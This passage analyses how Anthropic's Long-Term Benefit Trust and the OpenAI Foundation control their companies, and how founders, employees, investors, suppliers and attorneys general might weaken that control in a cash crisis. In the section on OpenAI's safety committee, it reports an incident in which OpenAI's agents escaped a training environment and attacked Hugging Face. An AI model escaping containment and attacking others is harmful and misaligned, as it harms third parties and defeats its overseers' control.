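One of the trust's four directors is a "designated" director. If the trust nominates someone to that seat, or tries to remove its occupant without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can withhold approval and send the decision to a vote of employees, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by TechCrunch. Zinner likewise notes an extra approval requirement for one of the four seats. A month before the filing, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported a plan to give staff a special class of stock for breaking ties on some corporate issues.

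The founders' share elects three of the seven directors. If the designated director sides with those three, they have four votes, and the trust loses its majority even though its formal rights are unchanged.

Suppose the three founder-elected directors want to accept a loan whose terms would force the early release of a risky model. The designated director agrees with them, but the other three trust-elected directors don't. The trustees try to remove the designated director before the vote. The nominating committee refuses and calls an employee vote, the employees back the director, and the board takes the loan by four votes to three. The trustees have failed to stop the loan even though they still have their share and their right to elect "a majority".

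Despite this rule, the trust can remove its other three directors without asking the employees, and it can remove the designated director for misconduct. A hostile workforce could reject the trust's nominee, but only the trust could propose another. A long standoff might leave the seat empty and the board tied at three each. Under the September charter, the chief executive would then have had the casting vote.

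The nominating committee, which starts the process, is not neutral because it includes Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and one of its seven founders. Nasdaq usually requires nominating committees to be independent, but it exempts Anthropic as a "controlled company" because the trust controls a majority of the board. Anthropic used this exemption to put Amodei on the committee.

Who holds the trust's seats also matters. According to the draft that Reuters saw in September, shareholders generally would elect the two Amodeis and a third director, not yet named. The board had six members in October, and Yasmin Razavi appears to be one of the trust's four. Razavi is a partner at Spark Capital, a venture capital firm, and previously held the seat elected by preferred shareholders. A venture investor can care about the mission, but the trust's directors have a majority only if all four vote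 together.

Mowshowitz may mean a wider power than the vote over this one seat. Popular AI says employees vote on "specified protections", which suggests that their stock lets them vote on more than disputes over a single director. Either way, the employees' vote has moved some power over the trust from investors to staff and founders. No one has tried to use the vote yet, because the charter that created it took effect only a few weeks ago.

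### Whether an override makes the trust stronger or weaker

Without an override, four people who choose their own successors would control the most valuable public benefit corporation in the world, and no one could remove them. They might quarrel, come under someone's influence, or misjudge the technology. The lawyers who designed the trust presented the supermajority override partly as a safeguard for shareholders against such failures, and they called the arrangement an experiment. Investors who know they can end a failed experiment should also be more willing to fund it. Investors without that right may ask for tougher contracts, which can constrain a lab more than any vote.

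In June, Fortune (2026) reported on a paper that drew a similar conclusion from a comparison with Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream company. The paper judged Anthropic's model better than OpenAI's and singled out one difference, that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could terminate the trust.

OpenAI's history offers some support for having a formal override procedure. Its board fired Sam Altman, the chief executive, in November 2023, apparently with full legal authority. After employees revolted and investors applied pressure, Altman returned four days later, and most of the directors who had fired him were leaving. Pressure like this may defeat a mission body even when no one can lawfully overrule it. A formal procedure at least sets a threshold, so the trustees can survive a dispute if their opponents fail to meet it.

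Sceptics in the AI safety community have long argued that a trust which investors can cancel will do only what investors tolerate. Trustees who know about the override may avoid provoking it, so it could weaken them even if investors never vote. The sceptics also worried that if a few large investors held most of the votes, a supermajority might require only those few to agree.

Nonvoting stock and the public listing have since eased much of the worry about large investors, but the founders now have the most influence over whether the trust survives. That is an improvement for anyone with more confidence in the founders than in Amazon, but it is an odd result for a trust meant to be an independent check on the company, because the founders are the people it checks.

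How well a supermajority requirement protects the trust depends on why shareholders would vote to override or end it. In good times, a very high threshold is hard to meet because investors want different things. Some expect the stock to rise anyway, some value the trust's reputation, and many don't vote. In distress, their interests converge. If the choice is between a rescue without the trust and a bankruptcy in which shareholders rank last, almost every shareholder gains from the rescue. The requirement therefore protects the trust well from impatient investors, but rather badly when investors are frightened. The same threshold also applies whether the trustees have failed at their job or are doing it at the shareholders' expense.

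Mowshowitz thinks the LTBT looks like a good governance body but not like an AI safety body, and Kingston saw little knowledge on it of how humans might lose control of advanced AI. Trustees chosen for experience in finance, health and national security might handle a cash crisis very competently, but they might also find it harder to resist a rescue over a technical risk that they have to rely on others to judge.

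### Who would decide in a crisis

A rescuer that wanted the trust gone would probably start by asking the trustees, because their consent would avoid any fight over an override. The trustees own no shares, so they have no financial reason to agree. But they would know that refusing might leave the lab's models with its creditors, and they could honestly conclude that weakening or ending the trust would be better for humanity. They could also trade, for example by giving up one board seat in return for a binding commitment on safety testing, and either kind of agreement would look voluntary in the documents even though the trustees had been under pressure.

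If the trustees refused, the founders would matter most. Their percentages are small, but Lichtenberg puts each founder's holding at about 240 million Class A shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offering price of $83. Each has pledged to give away 80%. If distress cut the price to $5 and a rescue held it there, each founder's stake would be worth $1.2 billion, with $240 million to keep and $960 million for charity. In a bankruptcy that wiped out shareholders, both sums would be zero.

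The pledge weakens the founders' selfish reason to accept a bad rescue, but a founder could argue that overruling the trust would save the company and nearly a billion dollars for good causes. The founders might still refuse, since they left OpenAI together in 2020 and have given up some profitable products, such as image and video generation, to focus on research and safety. But they have built their careers around the company, and few people in that position would rather see it fail than change its governance.

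Employees would have at least as strong an interest in a rescue. Their Class E stock is worth nothing in itself, but their salaries and the value of any ordinary shares they own depend on the company. Rijo reports that employees lose their Class E stock if they join a competitor. Those most opposed to a deal may be the first to leave for another lab, and they would lose their votes along with the stock. The remaining employees, who would decide a dispute over the designated director, would tend to be those who wanted the company to continue.

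Public shareholders would gain from nearly any rescue that left them something, but they could bring one about without the founders only if the founders were deadlocked. Amazon and Google's nonvoting stock would give them almost no votes, but they could still pressure the company as suppliers and funders.

A merger that replaced Anthropic's charter could also end the trust without an override. The merger would need a majority of the board and a majority of the general vote. The founders have enough votes to carry the general vote alone, and their three directors and the designated director would form a board majority. Delaware law generally doesn't give Class T stock a separate vote on mergers. Unless the new charter does, four directors and four founders could agree to a deal that ended the trust, and Dario and Daniela Amodei are in both groups. The trustees' main defence would be to replace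 the designated director in time, and they might need the employees' help to do that.

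## Checking what OpenAI's nonprofit controls

The OpenAI Foundation has more legal power over its company than Anthropic's trust has over Anthropic. The Foundation appoints every director of OpenAI Group PBC, while the trust elects four of Anthropic's seven. The Foundation can also veto a sale of OpenAI Group, and investors cannot override these powers. But the Foundation's directors can give up its control themselves, and most of them also sit on the board of OpenAI Group, which would be the company in need of money.

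### The share that elects the board

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and moved its business into a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. In December 2024 it announced a plan that would have left the nonprofit with a large stake but no control. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) traces the restructuring partly to SoftBank, which had made new funding conditional on ending the limits on investors' returns. In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in control. The current structure took effect on 28 October 2025.

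The Foundation's power comes from Class N common stock, which only it holds. Fried and Reiter report that under the company's charter, a single Class N share is enough to give the Foundation a majority of the votes in any election of directors. Selling new shares to others therefore doesn't dilute its power to appoint the board.

New shares dilute the OpenAI Foundation's economic stake. OpenAI's *Our structure* says the Foundation held a 26% stake, worth about $130 billion, when the restructuring closed. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees, former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. In March 2026 OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, according to AiSeek's *OpenAI cuts proposed valuation by $150 billion to $1.25 trillion* (2026). If the Foundation bought none of those shares, its stake fell to between 22% and 23%, depending on whether the valuation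 included the new money.

A rescue could dilute the Foundation's stake much further. Suppose the existing shares were worth only $25 billion and OpenAI sold $50 billion of new ones. The new investors would own two-thirds of the company, and a 22% stake would shrink to about 7%. The Foundation would still appoint every director through its Class N stock, so the investors would have a strong reason to demand that it give up that stock as part of the deal. The Foundation also has a warrant to receive more shares later, but it pays out only if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years, so it would be worth almost nothing in a crisis.

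Other shareholders have one power over the board. Holders of two-thirds of the votes outside the Foundation can remove up to a third of the directors in any 12-month period. On a board of nine, a rescuer with enough votes could remove the three directors most opposed to its plans. Fried and Reiter think this power has little effect because the Foundation can immediately fill the empty seats with people it chooses.

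### What needs the Foundation's approval

The memorandum of understanding that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with the nonprofit lists six things OpenAI Group cannot do without the Foundation's prior written approval. The list applies as long as the Foundation holds Class N stock.

| Act that needs approval | Effect in a cash crisis |
|---|---|
| Selling material assets, or agreeing to a "Deemed Liquidation Event" | The Foundation can block most sales of the business |
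| Issuing shares that vote on directors, with an exception for acquisitions | The Foundation can refuse a rescuer who wants votes |
| Issuing more Class N stock | The company cannot create a rival holder of the class |
| Changing the charter or bylaws, including by merger, in a way that disproportionately harms Class N | A buyer cannot use a merger to cancel the Foundation's rights |
| Changing the charter's statement of the mission | A rescuer cannot narrow the company's purpose |
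| Changing the corporate governance guidelines | New investors cannot rewrite the guidelines by themselves |

"Deemed Liquidation Event" is a venture capital term that usually covers mergers and sales of control. The merger clause gives the Foundation a veto that Delaware law generally would not provide and that Anthropic's trust may lack.

The exception for acquisitions lets OpenAI Group issue shares of another class, Class B, without approval "in connection with any acquisition transaction or similar transaction", presumably so that it can buy other companies with stock. These shares could not outvote Class N, but a rescuer might sell OpenAI a data centre business in return for Class B shares and so gain some of the votes needed to remove a third of the directors.

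The list omits borrowing, pledging assets as collateral, signing long contracts for computing power and filing for bankruptcy. Unless the charter adds to the list, OpenAI Group's board can do all of these alone, and the Foundation can stop it only by replacing directors. The veto over asset sales also may not cover a transfer of collateral to a secured creditor. OpenAI Group's charter dates from 2025, so under Delaware's 2023 amendment the veto applies to such transfers only if the charter expressly covers them, and the wording in the memorandum does not.

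### Decisions about safety

On most questions, OpenAI Group's directors balance the same three interests as any other PBC's directors. On safety and security, the charter requires them to consider only the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities) benefits all of humanity. They may not consider shareholders' financial interests, and the charter frees them from liability for following this rule. Not For Private Gain's *November update*, written by a coalition that had opposed the original restructuring plan, describes the mission's priority as a change from that plan.

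The Foundation also has a Safety and Security Committee. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the committee can order changes to a model or halt its release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. California's memorandum requires a contract between the Foundation and the company to give the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety.

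These rules are stricter than anything in the PBC statute, and they would matter most if a lender could stop its payments when OpenAI missed a revenue target. An ordinary PBC's board could justify releasing a risky model by explaining that it had weighed the danger against the jobs and savings that depended on the next payment, but OpenAI's directors could not lawfully use that justification.

The rule applies only to safety and security issues, though, and someone has to decide which issues qualify. Fried and Reiter expect the category to be wide because many AI projects raise such issues. But the board might treat the loan as an ordinary financing decision and accept the revenue target months before any model was in question. The mission is also broad enough to justify either releasing the model or withholding it. Directors could sincerely believe that release served the mission because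 humanity would be worse off if OpenAI failed and a less careful rival bought its models.

The committee has not prevented serious failures. *OpenAI Report Card*, a review that critics published in October 2026, describes an incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a training environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Shortly before the incident, OpenAI had dissolved its Preparedness team, the fourth safety team it had closed in about two years. The California attorney general's office is investigating the incident.

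The memorandum sets no minimum staff for the committee, but it requires OpenAI Group to supply, free of charge, the research, technology and staff that the Foundation reasonably needs for its mission. If they disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. If OpenAI Group ran short of cash, it might want to stop providing this help, but it cannot end the agreement without the Foundation's written consent.

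### Nine people on both boards

The OpenAI Foundation has 11 directors, nine of whom also sit on OpenAI Group's board. In July 2026 the Foundation added two finance executives to both boards: David Vélez, the founder of the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, the chief executive of the financial services company BNY.

The two exceptions are Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who has worked at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Christiano was appointed on 9 September 2026. He also joined the safety committee and, as the OpenAI Foundation announced, attends OpenAI Group's board as a non-voting observer.

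Both states had required a second director of this kind within a year of the restructuring. Delaware asked for at least two Foundation directors, including the committee's chair, who did not serve on the company's board. California requires "at least one current NFP director", in addition to the chair, to serve only on the nonprofit's board. Christiano was not a director when OpenAI signed in October 2025, so the appointment satisfies California's wording only if "current" means in office at the deadline rather than at signing. OpenAI had written that an existing director would "transition" to the Foundation's board alone, which fits the October 2025 reading. *OpenAI Report Card* accepts that the appointment met the requirement, but only just.

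The critics mainly object that the overlap already weakens the agreement. These nine people must serve the mission as Foundation directors, but as company directors they must also consider investors' money and, if the company becomes insolvent, its creditors. In a rescue, they would negotiate the deal for the company and then vote on whether the Foundation should approve it. The Foundation's veto would be much weaker because they would already have agreed to the deal. If a simple majority of the Foundation's board is enough, six votes would approve the deal, and Kolter and Christiano could not stop it.

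Some directors also have financial ties to OpenAI's suppliers. About two months after signing the memorandum, OpenAI agreed to a $20 billion contract with the chip maker Cerebras. *OpenAI Report Card*, drawing on evidence from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, names chief executive Sam Altman and director Adam D'Angelo among those who held Cerebras shares. If OpenAI needed a rescue, a supplier would be a likely rescuer, and a director who owned shares in that supplier would profit from terms that favoured it. The memorandum requires conflict-of-interest policies and a majority of independent directors on OpenAI Group's board, but the board decides which directors are independent.

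OpenAI defends the overlap between its two boards as a way "to avoid fragmented governance" and to keep the mission and commercial success advancing together. The memorandum requires directors who serve on both boards to attend annual training on their separate duties. In a May 2025 letter answering earlier objections to the restructuring, OpenAI (2025) told California's attorney general that it "is and will remain fully compliant" with its legal obligations.

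OpenAI's argument has some force in a cash crisis. A fully separate company board could agree to a large loan in a day, and the Foundation, which has no listed veto over borrowing, might learn of it too late. Fried and Reiter also suggest that company directors who don't sit on the Foundation's board might feel more distant from its mission and give it less weight. Having directors on both boards may therefore help the Foundation influence decisions it cannot veto, but make it less likely to use the vetoes it has. Adding more independent directors to the Foundation's board would preserve most of that influence and make the Foundation more likely to use its vetoes, but neither agreement requires more than two.

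### What the attorneys general can do

California's attorney general must receive at least 21 days' written notice before the Foundation consents to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, or a charter amendment that ends or materially reduces its Class N rights. Moving either headquarters out of California requires the same notice. The 21 days do not start until the notice includes all material facts. The attorney general may also hire experts at the Foundation's expense.

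A distressed company losing $1.5 billion a month would lose about another $1 billion during a three-week wait. Delaware's attorney general also gets advance notice of "significant changes in corporate governance", but the state's published list of commitments does not include the length of the notice period.

Neither state's published terms give its attorney general a veto. An attorney general who objected would have to persuade the Foundation or go to court. According to *The end of OpenAI's nonprofit era*, an article on the Effective Altruism Forum, both offices decided not to object, conditional on OpenAI's commitments, and reserved the right to go to court. The memorandum sends disputes to the Superior Court in San Francisco but sets no fines or damages. The most useful remedy would probably be a court order stopping a deal before it closed.

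Some important deals might not require notice. California's notice requirement applies when the Foundation is about to consent, so it would not apply if a creditor could seize collateral without the Foundation's consent. It also would not apply to a loan that left control unchanged. The Foundation must approve a sale of material assets, but the sale requires notice to California only if it also changes control of the company. The attorney general's office might still hear about a cash shortage early, because senior OpenAI executives must be available to meet with the office every quarter.

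The memorandum has no expiry date and ends only if the attorney general and the nonprofit both agree in writing. Lenders, investors and future buyers did not sign it, and it is unclear whether its terms would bind a buyer in bankruptcy. California also made its decision conditional on no material change in OpenAI's business that would require the company to update the information it had supplied. That condition seems to concern the restructuring itself, so a cash crisis years later probably would not allow the state to reopen the whole deal.

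The attorneys general have already made OpenAI change course. The two states got nonprofit control preserved, even though the company had planned to end it and an important investor wanted a simpler structure. But Delaware's review, during which the state hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis, lasted more than a year, and OpenAI was able to wait that long.

It would be harder for the attorneys general to oppose a rescue. According to the memorandum's opening pages, OpenAI provides thousands of jobs in California and more than $1 billion a year in economic benefits to the state. An attorney general who blocked the only available rescue might be blamed for losing them. Fried and Reiter doubt that the attorneys general would have the will, resources or political influence to enforce the mission effectively, and they see little that anyone else could do.

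### If someone offers money for control

Under the memorandum, the Foundation's board decides whether to give up the Class N stock. It must notify the attorneys general but does not need their agreement. Amending the charter to remove the Foundation's rights would also require approval from OpenAI Group's board and shareholders, so a rescuer would probably prefer that the Foundation give up its stock.

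The Foundation's directors have to ask whether selling control would further its charitable purpose, whereas an ordinary shareholder can usually sell to the highest bidder. The directors owe duties of loyalty and care to the nonprofit, its mission and its public beneficiaries, who in this case are "all of humanity". In Delaware the attorney general represents those beneficiaries.

Suppose OpenAI is close to bankruptcy, the Foundation's ordinary shares are worth $1 billion, and a rescuer offers the Foundation $5 billion for its Class N stock. The directors would have to consider whether the Foundation could do more for its mission with the $5 billion or by keeping control. They could not accept merely because the sale would make the charity richer.

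Opponents of the original restructuring thought the nonprofit should nearly always choose control over a large charitable endowment, because a charity that only gives grants cannot stop the release of a dangerous model. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* argued that nonprofit control was so important to OpenAI's purpose that removing it would breach the directors' duty to the public.

The directors could reply that controlling a bankrupt company would not stop one either. If creditors would otherwise take the models and the staff would leave, $5 billion for safety research might do more for humanity than a few more weeks of control. This argument holds only if there is no better offer. A careful board would search for a rescuer willing to leave the Foundation in charge, and would document the search in case an attorney general sued. It would also need independent advice on the price,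 since both states examined whether the 2025 restructuring was financially fair to the nonprofit.

A rescuer might instead offer the Foundation nothing but a promise to keep OpenAI operating. This would be harder to justify, because the charity would be giving up its most important asset while much of the benefit went to investors, employees and lenders. The directors would need good reasons to think the surviving company would still serve the mission.

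The directors might also be entitled to let the company fail. During the 2023 dispute over Altman's firing, OpenAI executive Jason Kwon argued that the directors' duty could not be to let the company die. One director replied that its destruction "could be consistent with the board's mission". Fried and Reiter criticise what the board did but acknowledge that its legal duty was to the mission, without regard for profit. The present directors may be less willing to let the company fail. Of the directors who fired Altman, only D'Angelo is still on the board, and Gioino (2026) writes in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* that Altman selected the current board.

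### The delayed share offering

OpenAI is still a private company. On 8 June 2026 it confirmed that it had filed confidentially for a share offering, but gave no date for the offering (Barmann, 2026, *OpenAI Has Filed For an IPO*). In September Altman ruled out going public in 2026, citing AI safety and alignment (Revell, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public in 2026*). By 1 December the company expected to list in the first half of 2027 (EconoTimes, 2026, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*).

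Meanwhile, private investors have offered less than OpenAI wanted. In September it sought $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, and in October it cut the valuation to $1.25 trillion. *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back* (Dina, 2026) reports that OpenAI reduced the amount to about $20 billion at the end of October, after some investors cut their commitments during a sell-off in AI shares. EconoTimes reported that the smaller round was still incomplete at the start of December. A company seeking money at that valuation is not necessarily in distress, but investors' enthusiasm had weakened considerably in about two months.

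Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor who co-wrote the paper with Reiter, told Gioino in June that it "wouldn't surprise" him if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the October 2025 agreement if its structure made a share offering difficult. The memorandum would allow this, because the two parties can end it by written consent and it does not require court approval or a public hearing. Delaware would have to agree separately to relax its own conditions.

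OpenAI has publicly blamed safety concerns for the delay, and the wider fall in AI shares could explain the weaker demand, so neither the delay nor the demand is evidence that the Foundation's control has put investors off. But OpenAI would have a better argument for changing the agreement if it were running out of cash than if it merely wanted a higher share price. The attorneys general could then consider the jobs at risk and the value of the Foundation's shares. They could also seek a compromise, such as letting a rescuer choose some directors while the Foundation kept the power to halt unsafe releases.

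## Checking what power nonvoting and capped investors keep

Much of the money behind Anthropic and OpenAI came from investors who cannot choose a majority of the directors. Amazon and Google, two of Anthropic's largest outside shareholders, have no ordinary vote, and OpenAI's early investors also accepted a limit on their profits. These investors can still put heavy pressure on a lab that is short of cash, mainly because many of them also supply its computing power or have promised it more money.

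### What Class N stock carries

Anthropic's nonvoting Class N stock has the same rights as the public's Class A shares except on voting and conversion (Anthropic, *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). Zinner puts Amazon's stake at 14.6% of the outstanding stock and Google's at 13.4%, before slight dilution from the underwriters' extra shares. In *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*, Lichtenberg (2026) valued the two stakes at more than $300 billion at the offering price.

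Amazon's shares came from earlier investments. Anthropic (2026) announced that seven companies paid about $26 billion for 313 million Class N shares in a private sale alongside the public offering. Google bought another $10 billion of stock in that sale, and the other six buyers were Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and TSMC Partners.

Delaware law gives Class N holders a separate class vote on charter amendments that would damage their rights, such as a cut in their share of the profits. Amazon and Google would probably decide any such vote because they own about 95% of the Class N shares known to be held by outsiders. An Anthropic subsidiary, the Public Benefit Fund, holds another 847 million Class N shares, but Delaware generally bars a company from voting its own stock through a subsidiary.

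Delaware's courts read this right narrowly. In 2024 the state's supreme court ruled that holders of nonvoting stock in Fox and Snap were not entitled to a separate vote on charter amendments that shielded executives from some lawsuits, because the right to sue was not special to their class. By the same reasoning, Amazon and Google probably could not insist on a separate vote if Anthropic amended its charter to weaken the Long-Term Benefit Trust, since the change would affect Class A and Class N alike.

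Investors with nonvoting shares appear to have the right to sue over how the board balances profit and public benefit, because the PBC statute's ownership threshold doesn't depend on whether the shares carry voting rights.

### When the shares gain votes

Class N shares generally become Class A shares when their holder sells them to an unaffiliated third party. So although Amazon gets no votes from holding its stock, it can sell the stock to someone who will.

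*Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) sets out the share counts from the final prospectus, which can be used to estimate how many votes a buyer of Class N shares would get. Anthropic has about 13.37 billion shares outstanding, and subtracting the known Class N holdings leaves roughly 8.6 billion Class A shares. Google owns 1.77 billion Class N shares and Amazon 1.94 billion. If one unaffiliated buyer bought Google's whole stake, those shares would become Class A, raising the Class A total to about 10.4 billion, and the buyer would own 17.1% of it. The founders' single share has 50.1% of the general vote, so the buyer would have 17.1% of the remaining 49.9%, or 8.5% of the general vote.

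| Stake sold to one buyer | Buyer's part of the general vote now | After the founders' share lapses |
|---|---|---|
| Google's | 8.5% | 17.1% |
| Google's and Amazon's | 15.0% | 30.1% |

None of these stakes could change the result of a general vote while the founders vote their share together. If the founders' share lapsed, a buyer holding 30.1% would probably be the largest voter by far. Many small shareholders don't vote, and if the holders of only half the other shares did, the buyer would cast about 46% of the votes. It still could not elect the trust's four directors, but it would have a good chance of blocking a merger, which needs a majority of all the voting stock.

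Distress would also make these votes cheaper. Google's stake was worth about $147 billion at the offering price of $83 a share, but a buyer could get it for $8.9 billion at $5 a share. That money would go to Google, so it wouldn't help Anthropic pay its bills. The shares from the November private sale carry no lock-up agreement, though securities law restricts their resale.

### Amazon as a lender

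Part of Amazon's investment is still debt. Amazon lent Anthropic $6.2 billion through convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. At about $3.37 a share, the notes would convert in full into 1.84 billion Class N shares. They converted into only 293 million shares at the public offering because a contract limits Amazon's ownership to 12%. Amazon currently holds more than 12% of the outstanding shares, so the limit apparently uses a wider count that includes shares Anthropic hasn't issued yet.

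The rest became "rollover" notes, which convert at the end of each quarter if there is room under the limit. Anthropic must repay in cash any notes left at maturity. If Amazon sold some of its shares to outsiders, it would have room to convert more notes and could sell the resulting shares too. Adding all 1.55 billion remaining shares to the larger sale in the table would raise the buyer's part of the general vote to 18.9%, or 37.9% without the founders' share.

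While Anthropic's stock trades near $83, the notes are worth far more as shares than as a loan. If the price fell below $3.37, a drop of 96%, the conversion price would fall with it. The remaining notes have roughly $5.2 billion of principal, which at $1 a share would convert into about 5.2 billion shares. If the ownership limit prevented that, Amazon would remain a creditor for the unconverted balance.

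Google has a similar arrangement. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026), Google's purchase agreement allowed for fewer shares if the full $10 billion would have taken it over a contractual threshold, with a rollover note covering the difference. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) gives Google's ownership limit as 14.99%. These limits cap a partner's ownership of Anthropic partly by leaving it as a lender, which is a stronger position than a shareholder's in a bankruptcy.

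### Withholding money and computing power

Several partners have promised money that Anthropic can draw only if it meets conditions. Nolan (2026) reported that Google committed up to $40 billion in April 2026, of which $30 billion depended on milestones. Zinner calculates that $10 billion of conditional money remained after the November share purchase. AMD can invest up to $2.5 billion more as Anthropic receives and deploys AMD's chips.

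Rijo found that Google can tie its funding to revenue targets, while Amazon's funding depends on computing capacity. Anthropic blacked out the targets in the public copies of the contracts. Like a revenue target in a rescue loan, Google's condition could make it costly for Anthropic to hold back a dangerous model. Google could lawfully withhold its $10 billion without casting a vote or making a threat. The money is also least likely to arrive when Anthropic most needs it, because a lab in distress will usually be missing its targets.

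The same companies supply the computers Anthropic runs on. Cape Fear Advisors counts commitments of at least $110 billion to Amazon, $121.3 billion to Google and $47.2 billion to Microsoft. The companies also handle much of Anthropic's income. EconoTimes reports that sales through cloud providers' marketplaces made up about 44% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. The marketplaces collect customers' payments and pass them to Anthropic after deducting fees. A cloud company in a dispute with Anthropic might therefore be its supplier and shareholder while also holding money it owes Anthropic. Whether the company could delay those payments or deduct Anthropic's unpaid bills from them depends on the contracts.

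A supplier's incentive to use this power depends partly on how much it needs Anthropic's business. Cape Fear Advisors estimates that Anthropic's yearly commitment equals about 4% of revenue at Google's parent, Alphabet, 1.5% at Amazon, and 39% at Broadcom. Broadcom would lose so much revenue if Anthropic failed that it would probably accept late payment or lend more. Amazon and Google could absorb the lost sales much more easily, but they would also lose most of the value of their Anthropic shares, and they sell competing AI models. It is therefore hard to predict whether they would use this power. Zinner notes that these contract rights are not evidence that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

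Investors can also negotiate a direct veto. Under an earlier Anthropic charter, loops writes, certain decisions listed in a private agreement needed the approval of either 61% of the directors or the one director elected by voting preferred shareholders. With seven directors, 61% meant five, so the trust's four could not have approved such a decision on their own. The September 2026 charter had dropped that rule, but issuing some shares without the same director's approval would still give other investors protection against dilution.

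A new investor could ask for something similar in a crisis, as MPower's rescuers did. A contractual veto works even if the investor's shares carry no votes.

### OpenAI's capped returns

OpenAI's for-profit subsidiary, created in 2019, originally capped its first outside investors' returns at 100 times what they had put in, with any excess going to the nonprofit. Later investors had lower caps. OpenAI advised investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation".

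OpenAI's cap on investor returns would have had no effect in a distressed sale, because it limited only very large gains. An investor who put in $10 million under the 100-times cap could receive at most $1 billion. If the stake would otherwise have paid $3 billion, the nonprofit would have received the other $2 billion. But if OpenAI had run out of money and a sale had paid the investor only $4 million, the investor would have kept all of it and lost $6 million, just as without a cap.

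In the restructuring of 28 October 2025, investors exchanged their capped interests for ordinary stock in OpenAI Group, which has uncapped returns. The nonprofit gave up its claim to returns above the caps and received its 26% stake and the warrant for more shares. It will probably receive much less money if OpenAI is extremely successful, but it may be better off in a distressed sale. If $10 billion were left after OpenAI had paid its debts, and all shares ranked equally, a 22% stake would bring the nonprofit $2.2 billion. Under the old arrangement, investors still far below their caps might have taken the whole amount.

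OpenAI's caps limited how much money an investor could take out, while separate provisions gave the nonprofit control by letting it choose the board. OpenAI could have given its capped investors votes, and when it removed the caps in 2025, the nonprofit still appointed every director. Removing the caps therefore mattered less for control than it might seem.

The way the caps ended is more worrying, because SoftBank could not vote to remove them but made new funding conditional on their removal, and OpenAI agreed. OpenAI was growing quickly at the time and had other investors to turn to. A lab with four months of cash would find such a condition much harder to refuse.

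### Microsoft's stake and its licence

Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board when the directors fired Sam Altman in 2023, and it learned of the firing only shortly before the public did. It got a nonvoting observer seat after Altman returned, then gave it up in July 2024.

Microsoft's stake in OpenAI was roughly 27%, worth about $135 billion, at the October 2025 restructuring. If Microsoft bought none of the shares that OpenAI sold in March 2026, its stake has since fallen to between 23% and 24%, and it may have lost the power to block, on its own, the removal of a director the Foundation wants to keep. Such a removal takes two-thirds of the votes outside the Foundation. If all those shares carry equal votes, Microsoft had about 36% of them in October 2025, more than the one-third needed to block a removal, but only about 30% after March.

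Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology matter more. Under the agreement the companies announced on 28 October 2025, Microsoft may use OpenAI's models and products through 2032. These rights cover models developed after OpenAI reaches artificial general intelligence, subject to safety guardrails, but not consumer hardware. Microsoft also obtained access to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or until an expert panel confirmed that OpenAI had reached artificial general intelligence, whichever came first. OpenAI committed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing.

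The companies amended the deal in April 2026. Microsoft's licence to the models and products still runs through 2032, but it is no longer exclusive. OpenAI must keep paying Microsoft part of its revenue through 2030, up to a fixed total.

The Foundation can appoint an entirely new board for OpenAI Group, but that board would inherit the licence to Microsoft. Microsoft is therefore under less pressure than most investors to rescue OpenAI in a cash crisis. Most investors would lose access to the technology if OpenAI closed, so they have a reason to rescue it even on poor terms. Microsoft could keep using the models it already had, at least if the licence survived any bankruptcy, and it could demand a high price for new money. But if OpenAI closed, Microsoft would lose a large customer and most of the value of its shares, and would get no new models to license.

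### The FTX sale

FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that was a large holder of nonvoting Anthropic stock, went bankrupt in November 2022. The year before, its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had used an FTX subsidiary to buy about 8% of Anthropic for $500 million, according to Unchained.

FTX's managers in bankruptcy sold the stake to raise money for its creditors. In March 2024 they agreed to sell two-thirds of it, 29.5 million shares, to 24 buyers for $884 million, or about $30 a share, according to The Block's *FTX to sell two-thirds of Anthropic stake for $884 million*. The largest buyer, at $500 million, was ATIC Third International Investment Company, which Data Center Dynamics describes as a sovereign wealth fund owned by the government of Abu Dhabi. Jane Street, a trading firm where Bankman-Fried had once worked, paid nearly $100 million. Blockworks' *FTX to sell $884M of Anthropic shares*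 reports that funds managed by Fidelity bought nearly 1.5 million shares for over $44 million. FTX sold the remaining third later that year for about $450 million, for a total of roughly $1.3 billion, more than two and a half times what it had paid.

FTX had held nonvoting Anthropic stock, and the shares stayed nonvoting after the sale. Anthropic still had some say over who bought them. CNBC reported at the time that the Amodeis could object to a proposed buyer, and that Anthropic had ruled out Saudi money on national security grounds. Anthropic did not oppose the sale to Abu Dhabi.

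A similar sale of Class N stock today would end differently, because the shares would generally become voting Class A stock when unaffiliated buyers acquired them. A partner's bankruptcy could therefore give Anthropic new voting shareholders even if Anthropic itself were financially healthy.

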